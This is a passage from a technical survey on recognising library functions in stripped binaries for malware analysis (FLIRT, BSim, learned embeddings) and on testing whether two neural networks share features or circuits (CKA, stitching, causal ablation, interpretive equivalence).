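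These averages use the rule that came closest for each program, but an analyst wouldn't know in advance which of the four that was. For vim, the rule based on the largest empty area found the exact boundary, while the rule based on the distance to main missed it by 75% of the program. For radare2, the first rule was off by 70% on average and the second by 0.2%. Cozzi trained a classifier to choose the rule, and it was right for 99% of the malware in the test set, but always choosing the same rule would have been right for about 90%. Cozzi doubted that the result would hold for more complex software.

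An error of 1% or 2% of a program can be large compared with its user code. In the OpenSSH programs, the best rule was off by 1.5% on average, and some of them contain less than 1% user code. BinCut would also fail if a linker placed user code on both sides of a library, although Cozzi never came across this.

Small errors in removing library code can affect comparisons between programs. Cozzi used BinCut to remove library code from 952 samples labelled as Tsunami, another family of IoT malware, before grouping them by similarity. The grouping revealed related samples that an earlier analysis had missed. It also weakly linked Tsunami to a scanning program that shares no user code with it, because BinCut had misclassified three C library functions as user code.

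### Other versions and other settings

A signature can miss a function that is in the program, usually because the signature maker used a different version of the library or compiled it with different settings. Unterbrink's Nim signatures failed on his own test program because the compiled code differed slightly. Even identical source code can produce different compiled code, because the compiler chooses the registers, orders the instructions and may replace some of them with faster ones.

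Analysts can often make the right signatures for a Rust program once they have the binary. Rust binaries typically contain an identifier for the exact compiler version, along with the names and versions of the libraries they use. RIFT extracts this information, downloads that compiler and those libraries, compiles them and runs Hex-Rays' tools on the result to make FLIRT signatures. When Microsoft tried this on the RALord ransomware, the signatures identified most of the library and compiler code in its main function. The method doesn't work well if the version information is missing.

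RIFT can also look for similar rather than identical functions. This finds some that the signatures miss, but it produces more wrong matches and can take several hours.

Some libraries, such as a company's private library or one released last week, have no public signatures. Akabane and Okamoto made patterns only for C libraries. They left Go and Rust programs to future work, as well as programs built with Clang, another common compiler.

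### Inlining

A compiler can also remove a library function from the program altogether. An optimising compiler will often inline a short function, writing its instructions directly into the calling function and simplifying them there. *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries* (Ahmed, Devanbu and Sawant, 2021) gives an example from a program on GitHub whose source code uses the library function strcpy to copy the text "/mgmt/" into memory.

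The optimised program does not call strcpy here. Instead, it stores three numbers, 6D676D2F, 2F74 and 0 in hexadecimal. Intel processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so the bytes in memory are 2F 6D 67 6D 74 2F 00. These are the codes for the six characters of "/mgmt/", followed by the zero that marks the end of a string in C. The result is the same as calling strcpy, but there is no strcpy code here for a function signature to match.

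Decompilers, which translate machine code into something like C, have special patterns for inlined library functions. Ahmed and colleagues tested two of them, Hex-Rays' decompiler and Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency. They compiled C projects from GitHub and checked which library calls in the source code each tool recovered, whether or not the compiler had inlined them. Recall is the share of the real calls that the tool found, and precision is the share of its reported calls that were correct:

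| Optimisation setting | Hex-Rays recall | Hex-Rays precision | Ghidra recall | Ghidra precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 (lowest tested) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| O2 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| O3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Of (highest) | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

At the highest setting, both tools missed more than 70% of the calls. The choice of programs may explain part of the decline, since the researchers used different files for each setting and had only 29 for O1.

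The low precision is more surprising, because FLIRT's designers tried hard to avoid wrong names. At O3, more than half of the calls that Hex-Rays' tool reported were wrong by this count. But the count is too harsh, because it treats printf_chk as an error where the source code has printf, although printf_chk is just printf with extra checks. Ahmed and colleagues looked at ten functions with apparent errors for each tool and found that the test was at fault in three of the ten for Hex-Rays and three for Ghidra. The test also includes inlined calls, which a decompiler has to infer from fragments, whereas FLIRT normally has a whole function to compare.

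Ahmed and colleagues also trained a neural network, FUNCRE, to recognise the traces that inlined functions leave in decompiled code. Adding it to Ghidra raised recall at the highest setting from 0.21 to 0.34. The network could detect that a function contained an inlined strcpy, for example, but not exactly where.

The 97% figure for stelftools is a share of the library functions listed in a program's symbol table. Inlined calls have no entries of their own there, so the figure doesn't count them. A tool could name every listed function and still miss library code inside the functions that the programmer wrote.

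### What a name tells the analyst

Mirai has 588 functions, 13% of them user code, so about 76 belong to the malware and 512 to libraries. If signatures recognised 97% of the library functions and the analyst skipped those, about 90 functions would be left to look at.

The names also help with the functions that remain. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which reverse engineers could identify malware from a combination of six calls to a particular system library. A list of names can also serve as a fingerprint for the whole program. In 2020, Akabane and Okamoto, in *Identification of library functions statically linked to stripped IoT malware*, sorted 2,148 samples by the library functions they contained. Antivirus labels divided the samples into two families, but the function lists showed about 263 variants.

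A signature match can name a library function, but it doesn't show why the program uses it. A web browser and a botnet both call send and recv, but they differ in what they send, to whom and when. To find that out, the analyst has to read the calling code and work out the values it passes. The linker may also copy in functions that the program never uses along with ones it does, so a function's presence alone proves little about the program's behaviour.

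Identifying a function by name also doesn't show that it is safe. Static linking copies a library's security holes into the program, where they stay until someone relinks the program with a corrected version of the library. If the correction changed only bytes that the signature doesn't cover, the old and new versions will both match, so a match won't show whether the hole is present.

For ordinary software, these untested bytes hardly matter to an analyst who only wants to know what a function does, because code that begins exactly like a library function rarely does something else. But *Issues with FLIRT aware malware* (McMaster, 2011) shows that deliberately altered code can be given a library function's name. An analyst who has reason to distrust a program's author therefore can't rely on the name alone and has to read the most important functions.

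## How are library functions matched when the compiled bytes differ?

A FLIRT signature usually fails if the compiler chose a different register or put two instructions in another order. Other tools tolerate some of these changes by ignoring part of the code. The more a tool ignores, the more compiled versions of a function it can recognise, but the more often it also confuses unrelated functions. Four common methods, from strict to loose, are:

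| Method | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| WARP, in Binary Ninja | every byte, except in instructions that depend on addresses |
| Function ID, in Ghidra | the sequence of simplified instructions |
| BSim, in Ghidra | most of the small steps in the decompiled code |
| Learned embeddings | a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the function |

### Exact hashes

WARP divides a function into basic blocks, stretches of code that the processor runs from start to finish without branching. It then blanks out the variant instructions and computes an identifier for each block from the remaining bytes, as Binary Ninja's *Get Back To WARP* (2025) explains. WARP combines these into an identifier for the whole function. Even one different register changes the function's identifier, according to Binary Ninja's *WARP*, so WARP tolerates hardly more variation than FLIRT. If several functions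 have the same identifier, WARP can compare other properties, such as which functions they call, or let the analyst choose.

WARP matched fewer functions in one of six test programs after Binary Ninja enlarged its signature collection. A unique match shows only that no other function in the collection has the same identifier. Some of the new entries shared identifiers with old ones, so previously unique matches became ambiguous. Binary Ninja considers this an improvement because the lost names all began with "Concurrency::", a label that matching tools often wrongly give to small C++ functions.

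Function ID also looks for exact matches, but between hashes of simplified instructions. *rsleigh_fid*, an open-source imitation whose details may differ from Ghidra's, keeps each instruction's operation, such as "add" or "move", and replaces the registers, constants and addresses with zeros before computing the hash. Two functions that perform the same operations in the same order on different registers therefore get the same hash. A second, more specific hash also takes into account the functions they call.

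An added or reordered instruction still changes the hash. Pen Test Partners' *Fuzzy matching with Ghidra BSim* points out that a new processor target or compiler setting requires a new Function ID database, and that analysts of firmware (the software built into a device) rarely know these details.

The security company Trellix tried to handle these differences by making signatures for many versions of common libraries. Trellix's *No symbols?* reports that Ghidra processed about 171 million functions and kept 81 million. Most of the rejected functions were duplicates, because a library changes little from one version to the next. Ghidra also rejected functions shorter than four units of code, roughly four instructions.

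Trellix then tested the signatures on qBit, a data-stealing program written in Go. Function ID named 850 of its 2,014 unnamed functions, or 42%. The signatures covered only Go's runtime, the support code that comes with every Go program, so Function ID could not have named some of the remaining functions.

### Comparing what the code does

Ghidra's developers released BSim, short for Behavioral Similarity, in December 2023. It starts from the output of Ghidra's decompiler, which puts code for different processors into a common form and removes many differences that do not affect what the code does. BSim breaks this output into small pieces, such as a value passing from one operation to another. Ghidra's *Introduction to BSim* calls these pieces features, though they are unrelated to features in a neural network. BSim's features leave out the values of constants, the names of registers and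 the types of data.

Each function becomes a vector, a list of numbers that records which features it has and how much weight each one gets. BSim compares two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If two functions have 20 equally weighted features each and share 17 of them, their similarity is 17/20 = 0.85. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1.

This score doesn't account for function size. Two tiny functions might share all four of their features, but thousands of other functions might have the same four. BSim therefore has a second score, confidence, which Ghidra's help pages describe as a log-likelihood ratio. It adds points for every shared feature and subtracts them for differences. Two long functions that share 170 of 200 features would get a lower similarity score than the tiny pair, but normally a much higher confidence score.

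Functions that differ only in a constant have identical BSim vectors, so a similarity of 1 does not prove that two functions are the same. Ghidra's *Evaluating Matches and Applying Information* warns that copying data types from a perfect match can add wrong types to the program. Ghidra can show the two decompiled functions side by side, so the analyst can check the match before accepting the name.

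Sometimes a match can show which library a function comes from without identifying the exact function. In qBit, BSim found functions whose best matches had different names but all came from Go's runtime. Trellix's script marked these functions with the prefix "golang" and listed the possible names in a comment. An analyst who only wants to find the attacker's code can skip such a function without knowing which name is right.

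### Matching by system calls

Another approach matches functions by their system calls, the numbered requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file or send data over a network. The operating system sets the numbers, so they are the same whichever compiler built the program.

*Labeling Library Functions in Stripped Binaries* (Jacobson, Rosenblum and Miller, 2011) identifies library functions by their system calls and the values passed to those calls. This works well for wrapper functions, which do little except prepare a system call and return its result. It can't identify a function like _toupper, which makes no system calls, and it may not distinguish two functions that make the same calls but use the results differently.

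### Learned embeddings

BSim's developers chose which details to leave out, but a neural network can learn this from examples. Researchers compile the same source code with different compilers and settings to get pairs of functions whose bytes differ but which should match. They then train the network to turn each function into a vector, called its embedding, so that matching functions are close together and unrelated ones are far apart.

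Tang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *LibDB*, trained a network this way to help find libraries in binaries. They compiled 13 open-source projects under up to 120 combinations of operating system, processor, compiler, compiler version and optimisation level, and kept three of the projects for testing. If S is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the training error for a pair is

(1 − S)² if both functions come from the same source code,

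(1 + S)² if they come from different source code.

Training reduces the total error, which pushes S towards 1 for the first kind of pair and towards −1 for the second.

The network's input is a graph of the function's basic blocks and the possible jumps between them, with seven measurements for each block. Other models process the instructions as text. *UniASM* (Gu, Shu and Hu, 2022) replaces constants and many addresses with placeholders, so that "mov rax, 0x10" becomes the single word "mov_rax_NUM". Its model ranked the right candidate first 77% of the time on average for functions from different compilers, and 72% of the time across optimisation levels.

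A tool only has to embed the library functions once. To identify an unknown function, it embeds that function and looks for its nearest neighbours. LibDB's search took 1.1 seconds to find the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 functions among 18.6 million. However, an analyst can't easily see why two embeddings are close.

### Fifty false candidates for every query

Suppose that a matcher wrongly accepts only one in a thousand pairs of unrelated functions. If it compares an unknown function with 50,000 stored functions, it will accept about

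50,000 × 0.001 = 50

wrong ones. Suppose also that the right function is in the collection and that the matcher recognises it 90% of the time. Then only about 0.9 / 50.9 = 1.8% of the accepted candidates are right. For a program with 2,000 functions, the analyst would get about 100,000 false candidates.

A stricter threshold reduces this number. For 90% of the accepted candidates to be right, the matcher would have to accept at most one unrelated pair in 500,000 while still recognising the right function 90% of the time. In practice, a stricter threshold also rejects more of the altered copies that loose matching is supposed to find.

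Ranking leaves the analyst with one candidate instead of about 51, but the right function has to score higher than all 50 wrong ones. If the collection doesn't contain the right function, as is normal for code the program's author wrote, the top candidate is always wrong. Ranking therefore works badly without a threshold.

A tool can use context to remove candidates that score well by accident. For example, it could require that the functions a candidate calls also match those called by the unknown function. If one false candidate in a hundred passed this test, 50 false candidates per query would fall to an average of 0.5. The real reduction is probably smaller, because functions that look alike often call similar functions.

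Tang and colleagues' results show how much the size of the collection matters. They first gave their network pairs of functions from the same source code and counted how many it recognised. Then they added one function of each pair to a database of 18.6 million and checked whether a search for the other one returned it among the top ten:

| Difference between the two versions | Recognised as a pair | In the top ten of the search |
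|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | 98.2% | 70.5% |
| ARM or x86 processor | 97.0% | 18.8% |
| GCC or LLVM compiler | 91.3% | 23.9% |
| Lowest or highest optimisation level | 70.7% | 2.3% |

Both tests used the same network, but in the second it had to pick the right function out from millions of others. The second column may somewhat understate the network's performance, because the database contained about 25,000 versions of 997 libraries, and some of the results counted as wrong could have been copies of the right function from other versions. Still, a high score on pairs is weak evidence of how well a search will work.

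### Using the call graph

LibDB is designed to identify which libraries a program contains, which it can do without naming every function correctly. It first collects candidate libraries by looking for shared text, shared function names, and functions with similar embeddings. Then it compares the call graphs, which record which functions call which.

For each candidate library, LibDB keeps only the functions that seem to match and connects two of them if one calls the other, directly or through unmatched functions. It does this for both the program and the library, then counts the connections they share. A function that matched by accident usually isn't connected to the same functions in both, so it adds nothing to the count. LibDB requires at least three shared connections for candidates that it found through text and names.

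Tang and colleagues tested LibDB's call graph comparison on 112 binaries from 24 Android apps. Without it, only 15.3% of the libraries that LibDB reported were correct. With it, precision rose to 55.3%, while recall stayed at 93.6%. When they used only the embeddings to find candidates, the comparison raised precision from 12.2% to 96.5% but lowered recall from 38.0% to 32.2%.

The full system was still wrong about almost half of the libraries it reported. Many errors came from standard library functions, which appear in so many programs that they are poor evidence for any particular library. Tang and colleagues suggest using FLIRT to recognise these functions. Ghidra's help pages similarly recommend that BSim users count each function's matches and exclude functions with too many before comparing whole programs.

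This is a good reason to use strict matching first. Exact signatures can name the common functions with little computation and few errors, which leaves fewer functions for a loose matcher to identify. Microsoft's RIFT, for instance, applies FLIRT signatures first and then its slower similarity comparison.

### How good are the learned matchers?

By 2022, researchers had published hundreds of papers on comparing binary functions, but the results were hard to compare because the papers used different data and tasks. In *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022) reimplemented a selection of the methods and tested them under the same conditions. Most of the machine-learning models performed very similarly, though graph neural networks, which process the connections between blocks of code directly, did best. Models trained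 on general data did almost as well as those trained for a particular task.

Newer evaluations use much more data. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (2025) criticises earlier tests for using small or low-quality datasets and not analysing realistic applications. One of its datasets contains 12,453 binaries with more than 7 million functions.

*A Deep Dive to Explore the Reason for the Performance Decline* describes a case that helps explain why accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. The tool DeJina failed to rank the right function first because the variable names in the two pieces of decompiled code differed. When the researchers made the names match, the similarity score rose to 0.75 and the right function ranked first. HermesSim, which compares how the operations depend on one another, had given the same pair 0.86 without any editing.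 DeJina had apparently learned to rely on variable names, although they don't affect what a function does.

A matcher can also ignore differences that matter, such as the few instructions that may separate a vulnerable function from its patched version. LibDB gave the exact version for 60.4% of the libraries it correctly identified. *Understanding Binary Code Similarity for Real World Vulnerability Detection*, a study of 60,000 firmware images from 200 vendors, examines four factors, including the version of the vulnerable function.

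### Names from language models

A language model can read decompiled code and suggest a name without comparing the function with a collection of known functions, so it can also name functions that the program's author wrote. A study of firmware built with Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, reports 90.59% accuracy for naming with language models. At that accuracy, about 188 names would be wrong in a program with 2,000 functions.

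These names are weaker evidence than a signature match, even when they are right. If a language model names a function "copy_string", the analyst learns what it probably does, but not which library it came from or whether a particular manual applies to it. The analyst can check a BSim match against the stored function, but can check a generated name only against the code being analyzed.

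## When do two networks have the same feature or circuit?

FLIRT can compare bytes because both copies of a library function come from the same compiled file. Two trained networks, however, can compute exactly the same thing with different weights throughout. Researchers therefore use several tests that mostly compare what the networks do. These tests can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks, partly because they measure different things.

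### Why weights can't be matched like bytes

Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two neurons:

y = 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 1 the output is 6, and for x = −2 it is 2. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the sum, so they can swap places. The size of an activation can also change if a later weight makes up for it. ReLU(4x) is always twice ReLU(2x), so 1.5·ReLU(4x) can replace 3·ReLU(2x). The result is

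y = ReLU(−x) + 1.5·ReLU(4x)

| Network | Weights into the neurons | Weights out of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Rewritten | −1, 4 | 1, 1.5 |

Both networks give the same output for every x, but no weight has the same value in the same position. A FLIRT signature can mask variant bytes because their positions are known. Here every weight differs, so masking would leave nothing to compare.

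The freedom to reorder neurons is called permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. The random seed alone determines which one training reaches. Scaling adds infinitely many more equivalent versions, since the scaling factor can be any positive number.

A transformer's activations can also be rotated without changing the result, as long as the weights that read them are rotated to match. Suppose a layer's activations are (3, 4) and the next part of the network reads them with weights (2, 1), which gives 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Rotating both lists by 90 degrees turns them into (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), and the result is still 4 + 6 = 10. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument that if a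 matrix A transforms the activations and its inverse transforms the weights that read them, the two cancel out.

In an ordinary layer, ReLU limits this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately, and a rotation would mix the neurons before ReLU is applied. A transformer's main internal representation has no such function between the matrices that write to it and those that read from it, which is why Elhage and colleagues say one can rotate it without changing the model's behaviour.

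### Putting the neurons in the same order

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to undo the reordering. They trained two networks of the same design from different seeds and looked for the order of the second network's neurons that best fitted the first. One of their methods runs both networks on the same data and chooses the permutation P that minimises

Σᵢ |a(i) − P b(i)|²

where a(i) and b(i) are the activations of a layer in the two networks on input i. This is an assignment problem, like giving each of 512 workers a different job, and there are fast algorithms that solve it exactly.

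Another method compares the weights directly and needs no data. This is harder because reordering the neurons in one layer also rearranges the weights into the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the others. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can be expected to find the best orders exactly for networks with more than two layers of weights. Their approximate method improves the order of one layer at a time until the orders stop changing, which usually takes seconds to a few minutes.

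To check the result, they mixed the weights of the two networks. If the neurons really correspond, a network halfway between the two should still work. Let L be the loss, a number that measures a network's errors. The loss barrier is

max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

where A and B are the two sets of weights and λ runs from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the barrier disappeared after reordering. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it disappeared only for wide networks. On the much larger ImageNet it fell by 67%. For narrow networks, the search may have missed the right order, or the networks may differ by more than a permutation. There are far too many permutations to find out by trying them all.

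A catalogue would have to align many networks. *Git Re-Basin* does this by repeatedly moving one network towards the average of the others. But *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that averaging networks that are not yet aligned usually produces a bad network, which is a poor target. It instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results.

Weight alignment also assumes that both networks have the same architecture and that each neuron has one counterpart in the other network. Matching neurons one to one doesn't suit features in superposition, which are spread over many neurons.

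### Correlated activations

A simpler approach is to give both networks the same inputs and look for features that are active at the same time. If u and v are the activations of two features, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, their correlation is

r = E[(u − μᵤ)(v − μᵥ)] / (σᵤ σᵥ)

where E is the average over all inputs. The formula works for neurons and for SAE latents. It doesn't matter where in the network a feature is or how large its activations are, which takes care of permutation and scaling.

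Wang and colleagues applied it to SAE latents from Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, a language model with a different design. They ran both on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded the highest correlation between each Pythia latent and any Mamba latent. This best-match rule isn't symmetric. Several Pythia latents can choose the same partner, and that partner may correlate best with only one of them. The alternative is a one-to-one assignment that maximises the total correlation. Suppose that two features in network A have these correlations with two in network B:

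| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their total similarity (0.8 + 0.8) is higher than that of A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 (0.9 + 0.1), even though A1 and B1 are the closest pair. Best match seems more sensible if one network has a single feature for dates and the other has separate features for months and years. But it can make two networks look more alike than they are, because one versatile feature can match many others.

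A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the same meaning. Suppose that one feature is active on all numbers, which make up 2% of the tokens, and another only on years, which make up 1%. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is

(0.01 − 0.02·0.01) / √(0.02·0.98·0.01·0.99) ≈ 0.70.

When Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand, those with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Most pairs with more complex meanings had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore reject many pairs that a person would call the same, and it would also accept the feature for numbers as a match for the feature for years.

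### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, doesn't match features at all. It compares whole layers. Let X be a table of activations with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average, and let Y be the same for the other network. The simplest version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

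where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the same as measuring how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, then comparing the two tables of similarities. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a layer doesn't change how similar its inputs are to each other, so CKA ignores rotations.

Some older measures are also unaffected by every other reversible linear transformation, including ones that stretch some directions and shrink others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a measure generally can't be used to distinguish one set of activations from another. They also trained ten image networks of the same design from different seeds and checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in the other networks. This was true 99.3% of the time with CKA, and 15.1%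 of the time with the best of the older measures based on canonical correlation.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose one feature is active on half of all inputs, and another feature, equally strong and in an independent direction, is active on one in 10,000. The first has about 2,500 times as much variance. If both networks share both features, the rare one contributes about six million (2,500²) times less to CKA's numerator. Two networks could therefore have a CKA close to 1 without sharing any rare features.

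The score can also be low for networks that agree in other ways. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can put the distances between all inputs in the same order and still fail a CKA test, because one model stretches the distances.

### Stitching two networks together

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, object that CKA counts differences that don't matter and misses important ones. Adding 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer would lower its CKA, although later layers could ignore them. Shuffling the pixels of an image's representation leaves CKA unchanged, although it destroys the spatial structure that an image network relies on.

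Their preferred test is stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi had proposed in 2015. It joins the lower layers of network B to the upper layers of network A through a small trainable layer, s, while all other weights stay fixed. The stitching penalty is

min over s of L(A_upper ∘ s ∘ B_lower) − L(A)

where ∘ means that each part receives the output of the part to its right. A penalty of 3 percentage points of error has a plain meaning: replacing A's lower layers with B's costs at most that much accuracy. The penalty can also be negative if B's lower layers are better than A's.

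The stitching layer has to be simple, or it could learn to turn any representation into any other. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires that the stitched network be no more powerful than the two parts combined. Bansal and colleagues used linear layers, and as a control they stitched an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, so the stitching layer couldn't make up for the untrained network's lack of training. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise suggests using a random network to measure how much the stitching layer learns by itself.

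Even a simple stitch can succeed when the layers it joins do not correspond. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues connected late layers of one small image network to much earlier layers of another, and the stitched network could still be highly accurate. They suspect that the stitch finds a different representation that happens to give similar results, rather than reproducing the one the upper layers normally receive.

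The result of stitching also depends on the task. A feature that matters for one input in 10,000 can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a low penalty is almost no evidence of whether both networks have it.

### Removing a feature and watching the output

A causal test changes a feature and measures the effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, set a latent to zero during a language model's computation and leave everything else alone. If the latent's activation is f and its direction is d, this subtracts f·d from the layer. They then measure the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token.

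They did this within single models, but the test extends to pairs. Remove the matched latent in each network on the same prompt and record the changes:

Δ = logits without the latent − logits with it

If both networks use the same tokens, the two lists of changes can be compared entry by entry, and their correlation measures how similarly the two latents affect the output. This avoids the rotation problem because it doesn't require comparing the networks' internal directions.

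The test takes a lot of compute. Trying each of 24,576 latents on 100 prompts requires almost 2.5 million runs per network, whereas a single pass through the data gives every latent's activations. The test also does not show what turns a latent on. And a small change in the logits does not prove a latent unimportant, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss, or it may matter only on prompts that nobody tried.

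### How much similarity arises by chance

These scores mean little without knowing what unrelated networks would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises with layer width even when the two networks have nothing in common. For d neurons and n inputs, the part of the score due to chance grows roughly as d/n. Some of the models they compared had eight times as many neurons per layer as there were inputs.

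Their remedy is to shuffle the pairings. They keep one network's activations in order, assign the other's to random inputs, and compute the score again. After 200 shuffles they have a threshold τ that unrelated activations would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score and 1 is the maximum. If τ is 0.4, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.5, and a score of 0.35 becomes 0.

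Searching for the best match raises the score further. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest value, deeper networks get more chances at a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search after each shuffle and use the highest accidental value as the baseline. In their tests, this correction removed most of the reported trend in CKA for networks to grow more alike as they get larger, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

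Feature matching involves an even larger search. Suppose a latent is active on 10 of a million tokens, and the other network has 24,576 equally rare latents. An unrelated pair will both be active on some token with a probability of about 10·10/1,000,000 = 0.0001, so about 2.5 of the candidates will overlap with the latent by chance. One shared token out of ten gives a correlation of about 0.1. A best match of 0.1 is therefore no evidence that such a rare latent has a counterpart in the other network, although it would be far above chance for a common latent.

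Shuffling individual tokens is also too lenient a test, because tokens from the same document are related. Two latents might both be active in texts about football and have nothing else in common. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped data need shuffles that keep the groups intact. But even a good shuffle only tests whether there is any relationship at all. An untrained network is a stricter baseline because it shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and inputs alone.

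An upper reference point is also useful, because we shouldn't expect two networks to match perfectly if two analyses of the same network don't. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE on the same Pythia model, and SAEs on a Pythia model with a different seed.

### Four kinds of universality

People who say that networks are "universal" may mean any of four things:

| Claim | What has to agree | Main evidence |
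|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | which inputs a layer treats as alike | CKA, nearest neighbours |
| Same features | what individual directions respond to and what they change | correlation, causal tests |
| Same circuits | how matched features are connected | weights, causal tests |
| Same algorithm | the steps of the computation, whichever parts carry them out | interpretive equivalence |

Stitching fits none of these exactly. It shows that one network's upper layers can use the information in another's lower layers.

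Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next. Two networks can have similar geometry but different rare features, as the CKA calculation shows. Two image networks could also share a car detector but not the circuit behind it, if one builds the detector from wheels and windows and the other from headlights and number plates.

Two networks can also use different circuits to carry out the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite earlier findings that larger Pythia models use more components for a task although the algorithm stays the same. They also cite a proof that several circuits can carry out one algorithm and several algorithms can describe one circuit. So even a perfect comparison of two circuits may not show whether the networks solve a task in the same way.

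### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva offer a way around this in a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They define an interpretation as a high-level description of what a circuit does, and an implementation as any circuit that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

They treat two interpretations as approximately equivalent, up to ε, if the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations is less than ε. This distance is the largest gap between any implementation in either set and its nearest counterpart in the other.

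Nobody can list all implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples. It assumes that researchers have already found the circuit for the task in both networks. It then makes a variant of the first network by altering parts outside the circuit, which shouldn't affect how the network does the task. If the original's activations are at least as close to the variant's as to the second network's, the algorithm adds one point. It does the same starting from the second network, and repeats both steps n times. With s points in total, the result is

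Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the algorithms differ, each network should always be closer to its own variants, so s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0. If the algorithms are the same, each network should be closer to its own variants only about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and Congruity is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers: checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, turned them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so congruity may also indicate how closely two algorithms are related.

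For real language models, Sun and Toneva used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Scores averaged at least 0.73 within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between the families, which fits earlier studies of these models' circuits. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly close to a GPT-2 model, and they aren't sure why.

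They also prove bounds on the distance d between two interpretations, given the distance D between the networks' activations:

(D − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (K + 1) ≤ d ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + D + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here Δ limits how much the networks' outputs differ. δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each network's layers are from a simple linear relationship with its output. ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from its activations, and K is the largest factor by which a small change in the circuit can grow in the activations. κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation.

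The lower bound means that if the activations differ by more than the error terms allow, the algorithms must differ too. If D is 0.9, the error terms add up to 0.3 and K is 2, then d is at least 0.2. The upper bound is less useful in practice. Even if the activations are identical, d could be as large as κ₁ + κ₂, which can be large because a vague interpretation has very different implementations. According to a third result, Congruity should detect a difference between algorithms unless implementations of one algorithm vary widely or an implementation of the other happens to have similar activations.

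Whether two networks count as equivalent depends on the level of detail. A circuit can serve as its own interpretation, but at that level hardly any two networks are equivalent. At the other extreme, a description of only the inputs and outputs fits every network that does the task. Researchers have to choose a level in between. With congruity, they then don't have to write the interpretation down, but they still have to find the circuit.

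### Same inputs, different effects

The network from the start of the section makes a good test of these definitions. Let it be network A, and change one sign to get network B:

A: y = 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x)

B: y = −3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x)

The first neuron has the same activation in both networks on every input. Its correlation across the networks is 1, and so is the CKA of the two layers. Stitching A's neurons to B's output weights reproduces B, so the stitching penalty is zero.

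A causal test distinguishes networks A and B. For x = 1, removing the first neuron lowers A's output from 6 to 0 and raises B's from −6 to 0. The outgoing weights, 3 and −3, also show this difference, but a feature's effect is much harder to read from its weights in a large network.

Sun and Toneva's bounds don't help much here, because the outputs differ so much that Δ is large. If other neurons made up for the difference and the outputs agreed, the answer would depend on whether the chosen interpretation described this neuron's role or only the result.

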